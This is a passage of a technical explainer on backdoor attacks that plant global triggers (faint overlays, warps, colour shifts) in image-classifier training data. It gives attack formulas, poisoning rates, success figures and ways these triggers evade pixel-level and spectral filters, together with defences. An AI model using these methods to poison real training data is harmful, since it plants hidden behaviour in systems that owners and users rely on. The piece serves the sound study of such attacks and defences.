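# Backdoors planted by changing the whole image: faint overlays, warps and other global triggers in poisoned training data

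## How a backdoor is planted, and what it means to change a whole image

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained machine-learning model. When an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. On every other input, it behaves as its owner expects. Attackers usually plant the rule by tampering with some of the training examples. The research dates from 2017 and mostly concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "stop sign". The best-known early demonstration used a patch trigger, a mark confined to a small region of the picture, like a sticker. A global trigger changes the whole image, usually slightly, with a faint overlay, a second photograph mixed in, a small warp or a shift of colour. The two kinds leave different traces, and a check built for one can miss the other.

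### A second rule in the same weights

A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each point. A classifier passes that list through layers of arithmetic to compute a score for every class, then picks the class with the highest score. The arithmetic depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The trainer supplies images with their correct labels, a loss function measures how far the model's scores are from those labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

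An attacker need not touch any of this machinery. Suppose someone slips the trigger into a few hundred pictures of assorted things and labels them all "aeroplane". Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training problem that results as one sum with two parts:

minimise over θ:  Σ L(f_θ(x), y) over the clean examples + Σ L(f_θ(x̃), t) over the poisoned examples

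Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ(x) for the model's scores on image x, L for the loss, y for a correct label, x̃ for a poisoned image and t for the target label, the class the attacker wants. The trainer sees only the total loss. Learning to recognise cats and ships lowers the clean part. The poisoned part falls once the model connects the trigger with "aeroplane", since the trigger is the one thing the poisoned pictures have in common. Experiments show that the trigger also strongly affects the model's predictions on new pictures, which would not happen if the model had just memorised each poisoned picture separately.

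Planting a backdoor also takes very few images. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) planted a patch trigger in 150 of them, or 0.3 per cent. The attack succeeded on 100 per cent of triggered test images, and accuracy on ordinary images was 94.7 per cent, the same as for a model trained on clean data.

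### BadNets, the sticker on the stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set the pattern. Its first experiments used handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, in a spot that was always dark in the normal images. The researchers added the trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies false labels, added them to the training data and retrained the network. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. In every pairing, the retrained network gave the false label to at least 99.91 per cent of triggered images, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

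Gu and colleagues then digitally pasted a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto images of American road signs. The three networks classified 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, against 90.0 for the ordinary network. For the network with the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent, which a careful owner might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

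The networks' internals were consistent with their having learned a second rule alongside the first. The digit networks had first-layer filters that responded to the trigger. The sign networks had no such filters, but a few groups of neurons in their last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present.

### Measures of success, and kinds of attacker

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) defines it as a probability over images whose true class is not the target. Without that exclusion, a perfect model with no backdoor would score 10 per cent on a ten-class test with equal classes, because it would correctly label the images that belong to the target class. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy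 on images without the trigger. The attacker wants both numbers to be high, so defenders can't rely on a fall in accuracy on held-back test images to reveal a backdoor, as Xiang, Miller and colleagues point out in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (2020).

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned. A low rate leaves fewer poisoned images to find, but models need more examples to learn some triggers. Tajalli and colleagues tested an overlay on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.3 per cent, and the attack succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time. For a warping trigger, they raised the lower of their two rates to 2 per cent because models have difficulty learning such triggers from so few examples.

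False labels can expose an attack even when the trigger is well hidden, because anyone looking through the data can see that a cat labelled "aeroplane" is wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class and keeping their correct labels. The model then learns to treat the trigger as one more sign of that class. This limits the attacker to poisoning the images in the target class, which make up 1 per cent of a dataset with 100 equal classes.

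Attackers also differ in what they can change. A poison-only attacker can alter only the training data. Guo and colleagues describe one who puts doctored pictures on the internet and waits for somebody to collect them. A stronger attacker runs the training, as a contractor might for a customer without the necessary computers, and can also rewrite the loss function. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) adds a further route, editing the finished model directly. BadNets is harder to classify. Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest trainer and adjusted training settings in some of the digit runs, but the core of their method is data poisoning, and Tajalli and colleagues class it as poison-only.

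Of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues compare, the two they class as "imperceptible" (one warps the image, the other reduces its range of colour shades) both assume that the attacker controls training. The results for these two therefore do not show what an attacker with access only to the data could achieve. Defenders' access also varies. A customer who receives a finished model may never see the training set, in which case they cannot use a filter that searches the data for poisoned examples.

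### A trigger as a function

It helps to write any trigger as a function T that takes an image x and returns the triggered image T(x). For a patch, Xiang and colleagues give

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v

where v is the sticker, m is a mask with the value 1 where the sticker goes and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying value by value. Outside the mask the picture is untouched. Their formula for a faint additive pattern is

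T(x) = clip(x + u)

where u can be as large as the image itself, clipping pulls any value that has left the permitted range back into it, and a limit on the size of u keeps the pattern faint. Other global triggers fit the same notation without being simple additions. An overlay averages the image with a pattern, a warp moves pixels about, and a colour change recomputes each value from the old one. In those cases the difference T(x) − x varies from picture to picture, so there is no single pattern that a defender could subtract.

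Patches and whole-image triggers suit different attackers. A patch can be a physical sticker in the street, whereas Xiang and colleagues consider faint additive patterns better suited to digital files. But when every training example carried the patch in the same corner, moving it by one row or column of pixels at test time severely weakened the attack.

### How large is the change?

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the CIFAR-10 size, has 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3), each between 0 and 1. A 3 × 3 patch changes 27 of them, say by 0.8 each. A global trigger changes all 3,072, say by 0.02 each, which is about five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

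| Measure | 3 × 3 patch | Global trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Total change (ℓ1) | 27 × 0.8 = 21.6 | 3,072 × 0.02 = 61.4 |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | √(27 × 0.8²) = 4.16 | √(3,072 × 0.02²) = 1.11 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | about 22.5 dB | about 34 dB |

For the last row, *3S-Attack* (2025) gives the formula 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE), where MAX is the largest possible value (here 1) and MSE is the average squared change, which is 0.0056 for the patch and 0.0004 for the global trigger. A higher value means the changed image is closer to the original. The global trigger is almost three times as large as the patch by total change but smaller by every other measure, because squaring gives more weight to a few big changes than to many small ones. The ratio is the Euclidean distance on another scale, so it always gives the same ranking for images of equal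 size and is not independent evidence.

None of these figures depends on where the changes fall or in which direction they go. Raising all 3,072 values by 0.02 makes the picture slightly brighter, while raising a random half and lowering the rest by the same amount gives it a fine grain, but the table is the same for both. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) showed this by damaging a photograph of a boat in five ways with equal average squared error. Some versions looked almost untouched and others badly spoiled. They proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of matching small regions in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The brightened boat scored 0.99 and the heavily compressed one 0.69.

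A newer score, LPIPS, passes both images through a trained network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. A score of 0 means identical. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people a small image with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9 per cent of the time. Even before any fitting, network responses matched the human choices 67 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 63 per cent for both SSIM and Euclidean distance. Random guessing would match 50 per cent of the time, so all of these scores only roughly approximate human judgement.

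Real triggers do not always behave like the worked example. These are the CIFAR-10 measurements by Tajalli and colleagues:

| Trigger | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Signal-to-noise (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 13.2 | 2.84 | 0.811 | 25.8 | 0.956 | 0.0044 |
| Overlay | 230 | 4.92 | 0.191 | 21.0 | 0.784 | 0.0483 |
| Warp | 46.5 | 1.42 | 0.173 | 31.5 | 0.978 | 0.0043 |

The warp follows the pattern of the arithmetic, but the overlay moves the average value by about 0.075, nearly four times as much as in the example. The overlay is also further from the original than the patch on every measure except the largest single change, so a global trigger need not be faint. *IU* (2026) describes triggers near 19 dB as visibly intrusive and its own, at 26 to 34 dB, as far less noticeable, and reports that success fell as the triggers became fainter.

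### Three meanings of "close to benign data"

All the measures so far compare one altered image with its own original. This is the simplest meaning of closeness, and the one most papers use when they call a trigger invisible.

A defender who inspects a training set does not have the original images, so what matters is whether the poisoned images as a group resemble clean images as a group. Researchers measure this with scores such as FID, which *DSBA* (2026) uses to compare distributions of images instead of pairs. Images can easily be close by one of these comparisons and far apart by the other. Adding the same faint pattern to several hundred photographs leaves each one looking like its original, but averaging them largely cancels out the differences between the photographs and leaves the pattern visible. Flipping every photograph left to right makes each one very different from its original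 pixel by pixel, but the flipped photographs as a group still look much like ordinary photographs.

The last sense of changing a whole image is changing how the model represents it. Just before its final decision, a network represents each image as a vector in what is called feature space. If a cat image had the same vector with and without the trigger, the network would give both versions the same label, and there would be no backdoor. A working trigger therefore has to move the image in feature space, however little it changes the pixels. The triggered images may land among the clean aeroplanes or form a separate group. The tendency to form a separate group is called latent separation.

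A backdoor that changes the images very little can still change the features a lot. Tajalli and colleagues use the word footprint for any measurable difference that a backdoor leaves in the images, the features or the weights, and they ranked 76 attack runs by each kind of footprint. Image measures agreed well with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between image and feature measures was −0.09, or essentially no relation. The attack that reduces colour shades had the smallest image footprint of the ten attacks and one of the larger feature footprints. An overlay attack designed to blend in among the features showed the reverse. A small feature footprint can also mean that the model never learned the backdoor, but the same attacks had the smallest footprint of each kind when they dropped every run with a success rate below 60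 per cent.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) also notes that triggers invisible in the image can stand out more in feature space than a plain patch or overlay. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) finds no positive link between being hard to see and being inconspicuous to the model, but its result for BadNets differs from that of Tajalli and colleagues. Its information-based score rates the visible BadNets patch as well integrated into the model, whereas their feature measures place it among the more conspicuous attacks. The results most likely differ because the information-based score tracks how the network processes poisoned data during training, while the feature measures track how the finished network groups the images.

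## 2017: Faint overlays on face photographs

The BadNets trigger was a yellow square that anyone looking through the poisoned road signs would have noticed. Four months later, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (December 2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues spread the trigger over the whole picture and made it faint enough that a person checking the training images might miss it.

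They also assumed a weaker attacker than the dishonest trainer Gu and colleagues had pictured. Chen and colleagues' attacker knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data, and can only add a small number of examples. In their scenario, a company replaces staff badges with face recognition, and someone on the team that collects the photographs slips in a few dozen doctored pictures, all labelled as an employee who can open most of the doors. Anyone who later shows the system an image with the trigger gets in as that employee.

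The experiments used stills from YouTube videos. After dropping everyone with fewer than 100 images, the researchers had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They split these into separate sets for training, making the poison and testing, so that the simulated attacker never saw an image the defender trained on. The main network, DeepID, has nine layers and takes images of 47 × 55 pixels. Trained without poison, it identified 97.83 per cent of the test images correctly. The researchers counted an attack as a success only if the network gave the target label a probability above 0.85.

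### Averaging a face with a pattern

The overlay formula is

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

where x is the face, k is the pattern and α is the opacity. Each value in the new image is a weighted average of the two old ones. If a point has brightness 200 in the face and 50 in the pattern, an opacity of 0.1 gives 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 200 = 185.

The same formula can be written as x + α(k − x). Since brightness runs from 0 to 255, no value can move by more than 255α, which is about 5 steps at an opacity of 0.02 and 51 steps at 0.2. Adding the pattern at opacity α also fades the face by the same fraction.

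Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise with every value drawn between 0 and 255. To make the poison, they blended one pattern into a number of face images and gave them all the same randomly chosen target label. To test the backdoor, they blended the same pattern into every face in the clean dataset, at an opacity that could differ from the one used in training. An attacker can therefore keep the overlay faint in the training images, which somebody may inspect, and make it stronger during the attack, where higher opacity raised the success rate.

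These are some of their results for DeepID, as attack success rates in per cent:

| Pattern | Opacity in training | Poisoned images | Used at 0.1 | Used at 0.2 | Used at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26 | 83.00 | – |
| Cartoon | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96 | 99.89 | – |
| Cartoon | 0.05 | 115 | 24.20 | 75.44 | – |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
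| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

When a network was trained on 115 poisoned images with the noise overlaid at an opacity of 0.2, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the overlay's opacity during the attack. The success rate was 2 per cent at 0.1 and 97 per cent at 0.5. The network could learn the cartoon from a much fainter overlay. Training on 115 images with the cartoon at an opacity of 0.02, which changes each pixel value by at most about five steps, gave an 83 per cent success rate when the cartoon was overlaid at 0.2 during the attack.

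The backdoor was also specific to its pattern. The network never gave the target label when the researchers blended in a different pattern, even without the 0.85 threshold, but always gave it when they fed in the right pattern without a face.

Comparing the 115 poisoned images with the full 600,000 makes the attack look a little more impressive than it was. The researchers drew 90 images per person in each pass through the data to keep the classes balanced, so the relevant figure is the share of poison among the target person's images. An average person had about 470 images before the split, and 115 extra would make up at least a fifth of that person's total. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of images per person was already very uneven in the clean data, so a defender who counted them might not spot the excess.

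Clean accuracy also gave little sign of the poisoning, staying above 97 per cent for every overlay with up to 577 poisoned images. The largest fall, to 95.59 per cent, came with 1,154 images carrying the cartoon at 0.02. This is plausible because training on a face with an almost invisible overlay and somebody else's name is much like training on a mislabelled face.

### Why noise hides better than a cartoon

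At an opacity of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could clearly see Hello Kitty in the picture, like a watermark, but still found the noise hard to notice. They don't explain the difference, but much of it is probably due to averaging.

At normal viewing distance the eye blurs fine detail, so a pattern is visible only if it remains after each point is averaged with its surroundings. Random values drawn evenly between 0 and 255 have a standard deviation of about 74 steps, which an opacity of 0.2 reduces to about 15. Averaging over a block of 5 × 5 points cancels most of that variation, leaving about 3 steps. Where a white area of the cartoon meets a black one, the two sides differ by 51 steps at the same opacity, and averaging within each side leaves that difference intact.

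An overlay's shape also affects how noticeable it is. The cartoon has long continuous outlines and a recognisable face, whereas faint noise looks like the grain of a cheap camera, and hair or skin texture helps to hide it. Measures that compare images value by value do not capture these differences.

The researchers judged the overlays "hard to notice" by looking at sample images themselves; overlays were tested on human inspectors only later, with the warping attacks of 2021. Their judgement applies to the training images, where the noise was blended in at 0.2. The 97.43 per cent success rate came from attack images at 0.5, which are half random noise and plainly altered. With noise at 0.2 in both the training and attack images, 115 poisoned images gave a success rate of only 53.74 per cent, and it took 1,154 to pass 90 per cent.

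DeepID needed a higher training opacity for the noise than for the cartoon, perhaps because its layers, like the eye, combine neighbouring points and so lose fine noise. A second experiment fits this explanation less well. Chen and colleagues took VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million clean face images. They froze its first 37 layers and trained only a new last layer on the poisoned data, to imitate a defender with plenty of trustworthy images. In this setup, the cartoon needed 1,154 poisoned images to reach 92.70 per cent, while the noise needed 11 to reach 99.86 per cent.

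The frozen layers could not learn either pattern, so the noise must already have shifted faces consistently in feature space, and the last layer only had to associate that shift with a name. The comparison is uneven because the noise was stronger than the cartoon in both training and use. Still, clean pretraining is not a dependable defence, since it made one overlay attack harder but left another extremely easy.

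### Faint glasses, worn for real

Somebody standing in front of a camera cannot easily apply an overlay to the whole image, so Chen and colleagues tried a patch trigger, a pair of glasses pasted onto the face at full strength. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

They then combined the two ideas by applying the overlay formula only inside the outline of the glasses, at an opacity of 0.2. In the poisoned training photographs, this looked like a slight tint around the eyes. In the attack, the glasses appeared at full opacity, as they would on somebody wearing them. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images again gave a success rate above 90 per cent.

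The attack's success rate depended greatly on the choice of glasses. Large black-framed reading glasses succeeded 7.25 per cent of the time with 57 images, and medium-sized ones succeeded 22.13 per cent of the time with 115. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 images, every pair they tried succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

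The researchers also tested the attack with real glasses, photographing five friends from five angles each in sunglasses and in reading glasses. For each test they left one person out and poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four, plus up to 180 faces with the faint glasses added digitally. In sunglasses, two of the five people fooled the system every time after 40 poisoned images, while the others stayed below 100 per cent even after 200. The reading glasses worked less well.

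The physical attack was less well hidden than the digital experiments suggest, because it worked only when the poison included the real photographs, in which the glasses were fully visible. Glasses alone are hardly suspicious, but anyone who looked would notice four different people wearing the same pair, all labeled with a fifth person's name.

### An outlier test that caught nothing

Chen and colleagues tested whether a statistical filter could find poisoned images that people cannot spot. They averaged the whole training set into one mean image, measured every image's Euclidean distance from it, and removed the farthest 5 per cent. The filter removed none of the poisoned images, although they considered 5 per cent a generous cut for a practical filter.

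But they ran the test only on the faint glasses and on an attack that used a single photograph as its trigger, not on the full-image overlay. For the single-photograph attack, they made five copies of one person's picture, added slight random noise and labelled the copies as somebody else. In all ten runs the network then gave the false name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. The test's results on these two variants are not surprising. The noisy copies are ordinary face photographs with a little grain, so they lie about as far from the mean as the original did, and faint glasses leave most of the face untouched.

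The paper therefore doesn't measure how well a distance test detects a full-image overlay. A simple calculation suggests that the test would detect it poorly, and shows what kind of test would work better.

### Distance against direction

The worked example in the previous section used a colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and a global trigger that shifts each value by 0.02, some up and some down. Suppose that in clean images the values vary independently, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2.

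An image's squared distance from the mean is the sum of 3,072 squared deviations. Each averages 0.2² = 0.04, so the total averages 122.9. Its standard deviation across clean images is √(2 × 3,072) × 0.04 = 3.14. When the trigger shifts a deviation z by 0.02, its square becomes z² + 0.04z + 0.0004. The middle term averages zero, so the trigger adds an average of 0.0004 per value, or 1.23 for the whole image. That is 0.39 standard deviations. A filter that threw away the farthest 5 per cent of clean images would catch only about 11 per cent of the poisoned ones.

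A defender who knows the pattern can take an image's deviation from the mean at every point, reverse the sign wherever the pattern lowers the value, add the results and divide by √3,072. This measures how far the image lies from the mean along the pattern's direction. Clean images have a standard deviation of 0.2 in this direction, as in any other. The small shifts in a poisoned image all add up, and move it by 0.02 × √3,072 = 1.11, or 5.5 standard deviations. A threshold halfway between the two groups would misclassify about 3 in 1,000 clean images and 3 in 1,000 poisoned ones.

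For n values, a shift of δ and a standard deviation of σ, the two signals are

distance: √(n/2) × (δ/σ)²

direction: √n × (δ/σ)

If the attacker halves the trigger's strength, the signal along the pattern's direction halves, but the distance test's signal falls to a quarter because it depends on the square of the strength. A faint trigger on many pixels is close to the worst case for a distance test, because it changes each deviation slightly without making any image unusual overall.

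Real photographs depart from this model because their pixels are strongly correlated. If one point on a forehead is bright, its neighbours usually are too. Most of the variation between images therefore lies along fairly few directions, such as overall brightness or light from the left. If the same total variation were spread equally over, say, 30 directions, the natural spread of the squared distance would grow from 3.14 to about 32, and the trigger's 1.23 would be too small to stand out.

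A real overlay also lowers contrast, which can reverse the sign of the effect. Write D² for the average squared distance of a clean image from the mean, and K² for that of the pattern. After blending, the average squared distance is

(1 − α)²D² + α²K²

At an opacity of 0.2, this squared distance is 0.64D² + 0.04K², so the overlay moves images outwards only if the pattern is more than three times as far from the mean as a typical photograph. Random noise is much closer than that. Its values have a standard deviation of about 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.2 for the photographs in the model, so if the mean image is close to mid-grey, the overlay reduces the squared distance by about 28 per cent. A filter that discards the farthest images would then keep the poisoned images and discard unusual clean photographs.

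The directional test is difficult to use because the defender does not know the pattern. They would have to find its direction from the data, for instance by looking for one along which the images of a single class vary more than they should. The cartoon has broad light and dark areas, so it lies partly along directions in which photographs already vary a great deal. Fine noise lies mostly along directions in which they hardly vary, so it should be easier for the right statistical test to find, even though it is harder for people to see. The filters that appeared from 2018 onwards search for suspicious directions in a trained network's learned features instead of in raw pixels.

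### When the two opacities differ

Chen and colleagues trained on a faint overlay and attacked with a stronger one. Most later researchers used the same trigger strength for training and attack, and assumed that a mismatch would hurt the attack. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by varying the two strengths separately for seven kinds of attack, including the cartoon and noise overlays.

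These are their success rates, in per cent, for the cartoon on CIFAR-10 with 5 per cent of the training set poisoned:

| Opacity in training | Used at 0.05 | Used at 0.1 | Used at 0.2 | Used at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46.07 | 82.24 | 94.12 | 88.54 |
| 0.1 | 20.85 | 89.85 | 99.80 | 99.98 |
| 0.2 | 10.95 | 21.13 | 99.37 | 100.00 |
| 0.3 | 10.13 | 10.19 | 56.20 | 99.89 |

These rates include images from the target class, so a figure near 10 per cent means that the backdoor had no effect. Training on a faint trigger prepared the network for a stronger one, but the reverse did not hold. A network trained at an opacity of 0.1 and attacked at 0.2 gave the target label 99.80 per cent of the time, but with the two opacities swapped the rate was 21.13 per cent.

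The trigger works poorly if it is too faint in the training data. When the cartoon's opacity in training was 0.01, its success rate never rose above 38 per cent, however opaque it was in use. The noise needed more opacity than the cartoon, as it had in DeepID. With an opacity of 0.05 in training and 0.2 in use, the noise succeeded only 16.42 per cent of the time, compared with 94.12 per cent for the cartoon.

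Lin and colleagues looked for the cause inside networks trained on a patch trigger at different opacities. They identified the neurons that the backdoor had taken over and found that these neurons responded more strongly to stronger triggers in the test images. This suggests that a network trained to recognise a faint trigger learns to react to a small response from these neurons, which a strong trigger easily exceeds. A network trained only on the strong trigger may require a larger response than a faint trigger produces.

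They also tested a physical version of the overlay by photographing objects through translucent pink plastic sheets. The attack could succeed when the sheet was more opaque than the digital overlay in the training images, but failed when it was less opaque. It succeeded less often than with digital images, but whole-image triggers can evidently work in unedited photographs too.

An attacker who cannot predict how strong the trigger will be in use can mix opacities in the poisoned data. The paper's best-known figure comes from an experiment with such mixtures, but the abstract misdescribes it. According to the abstract, mixing opacities of 1.0 and 0.1 in training raised the worst success rate, across all opacities tested in use, from 10.61 to 92.77 per cent. In the detailed results, the 92.77 per cent is for a mixture of 0.7 and 0.1. The mixture of 1.0 and 0.1 reached 66.98 per cent, still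 a large improvement on a baseline that amounts to no backdoor. The trigger was a square patch and 10 per cent of the training set was poisoned, so the figures do not show what mixing would do for a faint overlay.

The choice of opacity also affects detection, and a weaker training trigger doesn't always help the attacker. It did make filters that search the training data for poison less effective. With the overlay, the share of poisoned images found fell by 34 percentage points for one filter and by 95 for another. With a patch, however, Lin and colleagues found that a weaker training trigger made trigger inversion more effective. This method searches the finished model for a small change that sends any input to one class, and there is more for it to find when the network reacts to many strengths of a trigger. The researchers recommend that defenders combine checks at different stages, since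 an attacker can tune the opacity to evade any single check.

### From one trigger to a family

All of this concerns a single pattern at different strengths. In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) ask whether a backdoor learned from one trigger can respond to related triggers that were absent from the training data.

The attacker can only poison data and does not know the victim's network, but has a separate dataset and a substitute network. The attacker uses these to compute one faint pattern, the anchor, and blends it into the training images. Afterwards, the attacker makes variants by changing the anchor's parameters within set limits, and keeps those that the substitute network represents much as it represents the anchor. The victim's network is not trained on any of the variants.

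On CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the training set poisoned, the anchor succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time and the unseen variants 97.1 per cent on average. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on five datasets and five network designs. Even with 0.5 per cent poisoned, the variants succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time on average in all 25 combinations.

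Their explanation uses distances in feature space. Images with the anchor cluster around a centre, where the target label's score leads the next-best score by a margin γ. Suppose that moving a distance d in feature space can change any score by at most L × d. The leading score can then drop by Ld while a rival rises by Ld, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Ld. The target label is therefore safe at any distance below

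γ / 2L

from the centre. If 95 per cent of the images carrying some variant fall within that distance, the variant succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever it looks like. The argument is sound, but it describes a sufficient condition. Feng and colleagues use L to interpret the geometry and do not estimate a global value for it, so their success rates are measurements and not confirmed guarantees.

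They tested the idea by choosing variants in other ways:

| How the variants were chosen | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Generator trained to match the anchor's features | 97.1 |
| Random, within the permitted set of directions | 75.0 |
| Random, then screened by their features | 93.5 |
| Evenly spread within the permitted set | 91.4 |
| Outside the permitted set | 10.1 |

Screening by features clearly helps, raising random variants from 75.0 to 93.5 per cent. Feng and colleagues conclude that a similar position in feature space decides success. But the evenly spread variants, which the results list under "bounded sampling" with no mention of screening, did almost as well. Staying within a limited set of directions around the anchor may therefore account for a good part of the effect.

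The failure outside that set is also consistent with what Chen and colleagues found in 2017, when other patterns and other pairs of glasses never set off their backdoor. A backdoor responds to patterns similar to its trigger, and the ones Chen and colleagues tested were too different.

The variants have an average signal-to-noise ratio of 24.76 dB, between the 21.0 dB that Tajalli and colleagues measured for an ordinary overlay and the 25.8 dB they measured for a visible patch, so they are not especially faint. Feng and colleagues call the changes visually subtle, based on such measures and on sample images.

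A defender who finds and blocks one trigger may leave others that work. In Feng and colleagues' tests, methods that change the network's features or break the link between trigger and label generally suppressed the whole family of triggers more strongly than methods that clean up each incoming image, but they often reduced accuracy on clean images more.

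## 2018–2021: Statistical filters that look inside the trained model

The outlier test of 2017 measured pixels, which a faint trigger barely changes. In 2018 two groups of researchers proposed testing a network's features instead. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, including the poisoned examples, and then examines the feature vectors it computes for those same training images. The defender uses this network only to find examples that look poisoned, then removes them and trains a second network for actual use.

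The method relies on training to amplify the trigger's effect on the network's internal features. If a picture of a cat is labelled "aeroplane", everything in it except the trigger is evidence for "cat". To fit the false label, the network has to learn features that change a great deal when the trigger is present, which should make the poisoned images stand out from genuine aeroplanes. This reasoning is weaker for clean-label attacks, where the rest of the picture also supports the label.

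### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this idea. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the suspect data and group the images by label.
2. Take each image's feature vector R(x) from one of the last layers and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which the centred vectors of that class vary most.
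4. Give each image the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from every class and train a new network from scratch.

Squaring treats both sides of the average alike, because the defender does not know which side the poisoned images are on. The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the filter removes 1.5 times that many from each class. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, it discards 3,750 images across the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of them are clean.

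The researchers tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with small triggers: single pixels, X shapes and L shapes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In the worst run, an attack on the bird class, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. Even so, retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained only on clean data. In most other runs, the filter missed few or no poisoned images. With their main network design, retraining always brought the success rate to within 1.5 percentage points of the clean network's, and clean accuracy stayed between 92 and 93 per cent.

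The feature measurements show why this worked. The singular values of a class measure how widely its feature vectors spread along each main direction. For clean bird images, the two largest were 1,194 and 1,116. Adding poisoned plane images made the three largest 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The poison had created a new direction with the largest value, while the two original values hardly changed. Even after training, the direction of the feature vectors was much more informative than their length, on which clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily.

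A class with natural subgroups might confuse such a filter, because the clean images in it already vary a lot. Tran and colleagues tested this by merging cats and dogs into a class of "pets" and poisoning it with images of cars. The filter removed every poisoned car image in all eight runs. But all their triggers were small marks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the filter works against overlays and warps, which other researchers tested later.

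### When the groups are far enough apart

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the filter must work. Suppose that a share ε of the images with one label are poisoned, that neither the clean nor the poisoned group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and that the averages of the two groups differ by a vector Δ. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

then some threshold along v flags fewer than a share ε of the clean images and misses fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones.

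The ε in the condition comes from the variance of the mixed class. Along the line between the two averages, mixing the groups adds

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance. If there is little poison, this term is small even when the gap is wide. It has to outweigh the natural variance σ² before the direction of greatest variance is sure to point towards the poison, so ‖Δ‖² must be some multiple of σ²/ε. Tran and colleagues call their choice of constants "somewhat arbitrary", and in a version for finite samples they use 10 instead of 6.

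In the idealised pixel model of the overlay calculation, the variance was 0.04 and the trigger's squared shift was 1.23. If 1 per cent of the class is poisoned, the condition requires a squared shift of

6 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 24

which is about twenty times the actual one. Missing this target does not by itself prove that the filter fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a class of realistic size, however, it does fail. The poison adds only 0.012 to the variance in the trigger's direction. With 5,000 images of 3,072 values each, chance alone produces a direction with a measured variance of about 0.127, and the poison would have to add at least 0.031 to affect which direction comes first.

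Real photographs make the task even harder. If the same total variation lay along 30 directions, as in the earlier example, σ² would be about 4.1 and the required squared shift would be about 2,460. When Tran and colleagues ran their filter directly on the images, the signal was too weak to detect.

Training can help only by widening the gap relative to the natural variation, since multiplying every feature by the same number scales both equally. The condition requires a gap of 24.5 standard deviations when 1 per cent of the class is poisoned, and 7.7 when 10 per cent is. These figures are conservative because the proof covers groups of almost any shape. Two bell curves can be separated at a much smaller gap if the defender knows which direction to measure along, but finding that direction is difficult.

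### Activation clustering

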